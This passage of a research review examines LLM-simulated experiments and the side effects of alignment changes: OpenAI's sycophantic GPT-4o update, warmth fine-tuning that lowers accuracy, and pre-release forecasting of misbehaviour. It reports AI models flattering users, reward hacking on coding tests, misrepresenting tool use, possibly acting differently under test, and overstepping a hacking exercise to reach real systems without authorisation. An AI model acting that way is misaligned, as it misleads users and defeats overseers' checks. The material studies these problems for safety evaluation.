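*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three language models on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which tried 11 ways of changing climate beliefs and behaviour. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as two ordinary statistical models trained on human data, but their errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 percentage points compared with 4.

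Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose the prompt whose simulated answers most closely matched those of people in the control group, as a researcher would have to do before an experiment. That prompt increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

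The largest errors were about behaviour. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief about the climate and environmental action was only 0.11 among real people, but at least 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A simulation with this flaw would overrate interventions that change beliefs but not behaviour. Li and Ji tested small models that newer ones have since overtaken, but a newer model that gives realistic answers would still need the same check against real effects.

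### Simulated social networks

Simulated users can also interact, so researchers can in principle study what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created a network of 500 users run by GPT-4o-mini, with personal details from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other.

Even this simple network developed familiar problems. Only about 8% of the links between users crossed party lines, and a tenth of the users had at least three quarters of the followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, each in a stronger form than a real platform would be likely to adopt:

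- Chronological order spread attention much more evenly, but strengthened the link between having extreme views and having followers.
- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party links to about 13% and weakened that link, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Giving less prominence to widely reposted material reduced inequality somewhat without affecting partisanship.
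- Showing more posts from the other party changed very little.
- Hiding either follower and repost counts or users' biographies also had little effect on these problems.

These mixed results broadly resemble those of the real experiments. However, the simulation measured who followed whom, while most field experiments measured attitudes, so the two are hard to compare directly. The simulation also left out users' enjoyment and their option to leave, so it could not have predicted that people with chronological feeds would spend less time on Facebook and more on TikTok. Larooij and Törnberg regard the findings as a starting point for further research.

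*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation with a field experiment that made YouTube recommend more news. The researchers showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users and added two or four news posts to each feed of 40. To account for the different amounts of news added in the two experiments, they divided the increase in news's share of users' activity by the increase in its share of the feed.

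| Experiment | Growth in share of feed (points) | Growth in share of activity (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Simulated users, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulated users, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Users who reacted to posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of their activity as of their feeds. The useful comparison is therefore how far each ratio exceeds 1, which is 0.36 for the real users and 0.33 and 0.11 for the simulated ones. The two studies also measured different activities. The YouTube study measured which videos people watched, while the simulation measured likes, shares, comments and follows.

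Moving the two news posts to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect in the simulation, raising reactions to news about sevenfold compared with placing the posts at random. Li and colleagues warn that this effect may be exaggerated. A person scrolls through a feed, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of the simulated users' reactions went to the first three posts.

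The simulation also predicts that people will react more to news if a celebrity appears to have posted it, which nobody has tested in a comparable human experiment. Li and colleagues propose using simulations to make such predictions before running the experiment with real users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) discusses how large a human pilot study should be to validate simulated results, and warns that long-term outcomes make the problem harder.

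## Have attempts to improve AI models' behaviour backfired in similar ways?

AI companies also make well-meant changes and discover the consequences only afterwards. An alignment intervention is a change to an AI model's training, instructions or product settings meant to make its behaviour safer or better for people. Some improved what their designers measured but made something else worse, much as removing reshares on Facebook reduced both misinformation and knowledge of the news. Others worked as intended. The evidence varies in quality. Laboratory experiments can isolate the cause of a problem but don't show how often users encounter it. The best-known failure was a public release, and the company has published no comparison figures for it.

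### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

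OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning, a part of a chatbot's training in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

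Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the following invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the training score is a weighted average of the main signal and user approval.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Score with 20% of the weight on approval | Score with 40% of the weight on approval |
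|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If a change moves 20% of the weight in training to user approval, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one. The same is true of a second change of that size if engineers test it separately. Together, the two changes move 40% of the weight, and training then favours flattery.

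The results of tests before launch were mostly good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought it felt slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that specifically measured sycophancy. The testers' impressions were the only reason it had to hold back the update, and it chose to launch.

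The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

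The A/B test may have correctly measured whether users liked the model in the short term. OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as a sign that the model was good for them, so the episode fits Goodhart's law. Because OpenAI was aiming for a more helpful personality, the sycophancy was a reverse effect, though it was a side effect if the change is judged only by short-term approval.

It is less clear which change was responsible. OpenAI has not published the figures from its A/B test or an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so the evidence against the thumbs-up signal is the company's own judgement. Neither of its two accounts includes an estimate of how much harm the update did while it was live.

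### Fixes that worked as intended

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was much less sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the main version's sycophancy score on fixed test conversations was about a third of GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are better evidence than the test score because they come from real conversations. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which of OpenAI's remedies worked.

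Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations of AI models, describes a swift backlash from users who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, so some users may have been angry about losing the choice. People who complain online are also not a random sample of users.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again to improve its replies to people in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. These figures measure the model's replies, not whether distressed users fared any better. The company also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a subject it had been researching in April but had not yet made part of its launch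 process.

OpenAI also successfully replaced an older safety method. Developers had often trained models to refuse dangerous requests outright, which works poorly for dual-use questions, whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI used training that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether to refuse the request. GPT-5 was safer and considerably more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI's own controlled experiments had similar results, which makes it more likely that the training method caused the improvement.

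### Training models to sound warmer

Many developers train chatbots to sound friendly, assuming that a change of tone doesn't affect the content of the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption on five models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then gave each model further training, called fine-tuning, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 that tested whether a model would promote conspiracy theories.

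The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by an estimated 7.4 percentage points overall: 8.6 on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average for any of the four tasks.

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as a user saying they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The gap between the warm and original models then changed as follows.

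| What the message contained | Additional errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Further tests helped isolate warmth as the cause. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, but the warm models performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

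Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. The researchers estimated the difference at 0.32 points per 100 characters, so length explains only about

0.32 × (877 − 734) ÷ 100 = 0.46 points

of the 7.4-point increase.

The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The three models fine-tuned on these cold replies had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals, which suggests that fine-tuning on this material does not by itself make models less accurate. Telling the same three models to be warm in a system prompt, without any extra training, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from warm fine-tuning.

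The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Commercial developers may also use more elaborate training, so we don't know how large the effect is in their products. Within the laboratory, though, this is strong evidence of a side effect, because the models became warmer as intended but less accurate. A developer who relied on the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusals would probably have missed the drop in accuracy.

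### Safety training that improved only chat behaviour

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high training score by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also behaved badly in unrelated situations.

The researchers tried to correct this with ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. The model then behaved well in similar conversations, but problems remained in other kinds of task, which the training did not cover. Anyone who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the training had worked. This was a partial failure rather than a reverse effect, because the model's behaviour in chat did improve.

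Changing the training instructions to present the cheating as acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its bad behaviour spread much less to other situations. One possible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions learns a general habit of breaking rules, while one trained to cheat with permission does not. The researchers designed the experiment to make cheating possible, so it shows that such a habit can spread but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

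### Do agreeable chatbots harm the people who use them?

Tests of a model's replies can't show how those replies affect people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. They then randomly assigned 800 Americans to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

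People who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies as higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions, so we don't know how many of these people later made up with the other person.

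In a companion experiment with written scenarios, a warm, humanlike style had no detectable effect on either outcome. Warmth training may therefore be dangerous mainly because it changes what a model tells people, rather than because people give in to a friendly tone.

Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot, so their results can't show whether people would be better off without one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money and how much to share with someone else. After people said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly gave them a chat with an ordinary AI model, a more sycophantic version, or no chat.

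The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Even so, compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the model to push those choices further apart. The more sycophantic version moderated choices less, but it did not significantly push people apart compared with no chat.

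The two studies are compatible, because in both, more sycophancy made people favour their own side more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary model also gave people useful information, and it improved their accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. A chatbot that is told only one side of a personal quarrel may have less useful information to offer.

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied people trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers" when any rising sequence fits. If the assistant offers only 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12, every example supports the wrong guess. Among people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. People who received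 random examples saw numbers that fitted the true rule but not their expectations.

The evidence about what users want is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already flattered people, so users may like agreement only up to a point. Companies don't seem to be making their models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend.

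Legislators have proposed warning labels as a protection. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot. A warning about sycophancy lowered trust, by 0.18 SD on one measure, but did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence on them. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on trust or influence.

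These null results do not entirely rule out a useful effect. The researchers had set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect of interest, but the 95% intervals for the label that warned only about sycophancy include benefits of up to 0.19 SD for how right people felt and 0.17 SD for their willingness to make amends.

### Effects over several weeks

People often use chatbots repeatedly, and the effects of a single conversation may fade or build up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

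People assigned to either voice ended up less lonely than those assigned to text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Those who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics. These differences are tiny, and they are not pure comparisons between random groups, because the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version affected. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4.

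Heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much people used it, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether having a chatbot makes people more or less lonely.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). However, they spent no less time with others, and their intellectual humility did not detectably change. The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result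 needs repeating. When 500 other people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how the appeal of a friendly chatbot changes over time. They adjusted a Llama model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a relationship with the user by joking, simulating emotion and sharing supposed experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

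In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment. Their emotional health was no better (estimated difference 0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to +0.05).

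People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. A company that compared the versions after one session would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' later advantage in engagement nearly threefold. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback, and Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that such feedback can mislead a company even when the company assigns users to versions at random.

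## How could the effects of an alignment intervention be predicted before release?

Developers can predict quite a lot about how a change will alter a model's replies, but much less about how it will affect the people who read them. Tests built from real conversations usually show whether a kind of bad reply will become much more or less common. Developers still have to run a trial on people to learn whether a change leaves users lonelier or more dependent. Neither approach works well for very rare or irreversible harms.

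### Test scores as surrogates

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a measure that predicts an outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. For example, regulators approved a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats. It was expected to save lives because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die of heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later trials linked the drug to a higher risk of cardiac death.

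A surrogate is what medical researchers call a proxy measure. It is valid for a particular intervention if the intervention's whole effect on the final outcome passes through it. In a simplified form,

effect on outcome = (effect on surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + effect by other routes

and the surrogate is valid only if the last term is zero. For an AI model, the surrogate is usually a test score.

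Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give less dangerous medical advice. In testing, dangerous answers fall from 4% to 1%, but the new version also refuses to answer 20% of questions, while the old one refused none. Suppose 10% of people who get a dangerous answer come to harm, as do 2% of those who get a refusal, because they put off seeing a doctor. For every 10,000 people who ask a medical question, 40 would come to harm with the old version and 50 with the new one, 10 of them from dangerous answers and 40 from refusals.

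| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 400 | 100 |
| People harmed by a dangerous answer | 40 | 10 |
| Refusals | 0 | 2,000 |
| People harmed after a refusal | 0 | 40 |
| Total harmed | 40 | 50 |

The test score improves fourfold while the number of people harmed rises by a quarter.

A record of past success doesn't make a test safe to rely on. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong correlation between a surrogate and the outcome is not enough. Across a company's past models, better safety scores might go with fewer incidents only because newer models are better at everything. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate could mislead, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. Applied to a chatbot, they are:

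- Could the change harm users by a route that the test doesn't measure, as the refusals do in the example?
- Could something else explain why good scores and good outcomes have gone together?
- Could the change improve replies to one group of users when bad replies mainly harm another? Training might remove dangerous answers to doctors, who would have ignored them, but not those to frightened patients.

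The answers are a matter of judgement, but a developer can ask the questions before spending anything on a trial.

Safety test scores and behaviour in use have moved in opposite directions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports OpenAI's results on difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The share of unsafe replies about sexual content fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for GPT-5.2 on these prompts, but in real use, prohibited sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. This doesn't prove that the new model was worse, because users may have begun asking for different things, but anyone who relied on the test would have expected an improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar finding from medicine, where models with strong test scores still gave unsafe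 or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions.

### What carries over from experiments on people

Goodhart's law applies to test scores as well as to clicks. If developers keep choosing the versions of a model that score best, the score becomes a less reliable guide to how the model behaves after release. Users also adapt, so someone whose chatbot starts refusing medical questions may reword them or switch to another company's product.

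Effects on individuals can also differ from effects on a population, as they do on social networks. A chatbot that writes excellent job applications helps the first applicant who uses it, but the advantage disappears if every applicant uses it, because the number of jobs stays the same. A trial that gave the chatbot to a few scattered applicants would find a large benefit that most people would not get.

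In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. Nobody can live through the same three months with two different feeds, so researchers need thousands of volunteers to average out the differences between individuals. A developer can copy a model, alter one copy and send both the same 100,000 messages. The developer can also rerun an odd reply, inspect the internal calculations that produced it, and retrain the model without the suspected cause. If an update combines three changes, the developer can build all eight combinations to find out whether a problem appears only when certain changes occur together.

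These advantages apply only to the model's replies. Two copies can answer the same message, but one person cannot live through both answers.

A mistake in a model update can also affect more people, since a field experiment on feeds affects mainly its volunteers, whereas the GPT-4o update reached every user within about a day. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Tests built from real conversations

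Williams and colleagues developed a way to predict, before release, how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing facts. The rate of each kind is the forecast, which the researchers check against real conversations after release. They have applied the method to four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

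The new method correctly forecast the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases. OpenAI's difficult prompts got the direction right in 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the prompts on that topic, so they could not predict a direction. The new method's only miss was sexual content, which rose with GPT-5.2 although both methods had predicted a fall. With smaller changes included, the new method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

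It was worse at predicting how common each behaviour would be. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
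| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, but the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. The method also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, and the rate instead rose two and a half times. This error is at least as worrying, because emotional reliance is one of the main ways a friendlier chatbot might harm people.

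Across all the releases, forecasts and results had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some correlation would be expected even without a good forecasting method, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption, but the results did not support that (p = 0.66). The forecasts were closer to the observed rates than the assumption was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The method is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating how often users will meet a problem.

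Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the software had replicated the product perfectly. They have since changed the software to address what they believe was the main cause.

The method also has limits that better software would not remove. The user's messages come from conversations with an older model, so the test can't show how people would respond to the new one over weeks, or what they would do with its advice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates assumptions that researchers can check with conversation data from those that need data on real outcomes, such as the assumption that medical advice benefits patients.

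The cost is moderate for a company that already has the conversations and computing power, but outsiders don't have the data. Williams and colleagues also tried making predictions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These predictions correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data.

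Models that act on computers are harder to test safely because a realistic test can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

OpenAI's alternative is to have a second model imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. To test this simulator, another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator could consult the original records and code, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator could not. The sessions came from OpenAI employees, whose work may not resemble that of other users.

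### Staged release with a held-out group

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This is standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to formally study how well it transfers to AI models. A staged release by itself mainly reveals crashes and complaints. To measure an effect, the company also has to keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a held-out group, on the old version.

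A company can use a held-out group to measure what a change does to people, including effects that build up or fade over time, as the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The company also has to measure the right outcomes, since time spent with a chatbot can rise because the chatbot is useful or because its users are lonely.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) says many companies are unwilling to deal with the practical problems of running two versions of a model, and that a worldwide launch leaves no control group. It proposes comparing users of the same version who rely on different abilities of the model. In simulated data with a known effect, this method recovered 81% to 88% of it. The method assumes that people who use a chatbot for programming and people who use it for advice don't differ in other ways that matter, which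 is harder to believe about real users.

Even a randomized experiment can understate an effect when users interact through the product, such as by sharing an AI assistant in a group chat. A formula in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) implies that permanently withholding such a feature from a tenth of users would shrink its measured effect by at least a tenth, because some of the people its users interact with don't have it.

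A staged release also exposes people to any flaws in the new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping criteria that the developer sets beforehand. This prevents a team that wants to launch from deciding, once complaints arrive, that the problems are not serious enough to stop the release.

### Re-testing after a change is withdrawn

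A company can restore an old model exactly, but this won't necessarily undo the newer version's effects on users. People on X kept following the same accounts after the algorithm was switched off. Similarly, a chatbot's users might remain attached to it, or keep a false belief, after the company withdraws the version responsible.

Measuring both the model and its users again after a withdrawal would show which effects last and can help identify the cause. If flattery disappears when a company removes a training signal and returns when researchers restore it in a test copy, the signal is very probably responsible. None of this helps people the change has already harmed irreversibly, and withdrawal can upset users, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o.

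To make such comparisons, a company needs a record of how earlier versions behaved. Storing old replies costs very little compared with following users for months. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests comparing each version's responses with those of the original version as well as the previous one, which can reveal gradual changes. If a company accepts any update that raises the rate of flattering replies by less than 1 percentage point, ten updates that each add 0.8 points would all pass, but the rate would have risen by 8 points.

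### Forecasts and side effects recorded in advance

Writing down a forecast before seeing the results takes almost no effort and makes it harder to explain away a failure. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and the rule for scoring them. They later found they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value for their main hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66. Because they had already fixed the hypothesis and the scoring rule, they could not switch to a more flattering comparison. However, their final forecasts were not strictly made before release, because they improved the software after GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

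Developers can also list the side effects they will measure. VanderWeele's first question, how a change could do harm without affecting the main score, is a good guide. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments on warm chatbots suggest that anyone who changes a model's tone should also measure its accuracy, especially when users are sad or mistaken. But each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm, so developers should name a few main measures and apply a stricter threshold to the rest.

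Averages can hide side effects even when testers track the right measure. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions make different decisions about the same request, such as whether to answer or refuse. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, a new version refuses 300 that the old one answered and answers 300 that the old one refused. The refusal rate stays the same even though 6% of the decisions changed, and someone should read those 600 requests. The count doesn't detect changes in what the answers contain.

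Williams and colleagues also had software search the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, because no list covers a problem nobody has thought of. They say this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Margins for "no effect"

A developer who finds no significant harm may simply have run too small a test. A stated margin prevents this mistake. Before the trial, the developer names the smallest worsening that it would consider unacceptable, and afterwards it treats the change as safe on that measure only if the confidence interval excludes a worsening that large. If the margin is 0.02 SD of well-being and the change truly has no effect, the rule of 2.8 standard errors gives

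2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 39,200 people

in each group. That is beyond most academic teams but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The statistics cannot settle what the margin should be, and a loss that is negligible for one person may not be negligible across a whole population.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test in which nothing goes wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result can establish. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 299 prompts is

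0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.05

Finding no failures in 299 prompts is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For similar evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. If either assumption is false, a larger test does not fix the problem.

### Rare and catastrophic harms

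A live trial detects a harm by allowing it to happen. Suppose a change doubles the rate of some harm from p to 2p, where p is small. To detect this reliably, a trial needs about

2.8² × 3p ÷ p² = 23.5 ÷ p people

in each group. For a harm that normally affects 1 person in 1,000, that is 23,500 people. For one that affects 1 in a million, it is 23.5 million. In both cases the number of extra people harmed during the trial is the same:

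p × (23.5 ÷ p) = 23.5

It is acceptable to find a fault through an experiment that gives 24 extra people a wrong recipe, but not through one that causes 24 extra suicides. Stopping the experiment early when harms accumulate would reduce the number of deaths, but not to zero. A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would also harm the held-out group, so comparing the two groups would no longer reveal the effect.

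Replaying conversations harms no one, but a limited sample can miss rare failures. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues' audit could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 2,900 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimates to account for it.

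An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more information than an ordinary prompt. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack makes an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean replies to ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model misbehaves 1 time in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. This method is weaker in practice because nobody knows the two percentages for a real attack on a new model, and an attack that fails against every model provides no evidence about any of them.

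Even a search for past incidents can miss some. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

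For catastrophic risks, developers have to combine indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on experience with earlier models, alignment tests, limits on what the models can do, and monitoring of their use inside the company. It also acknowledges that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some misbehaviour may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

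In October, METR, which ran the trial of AI coding tools, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

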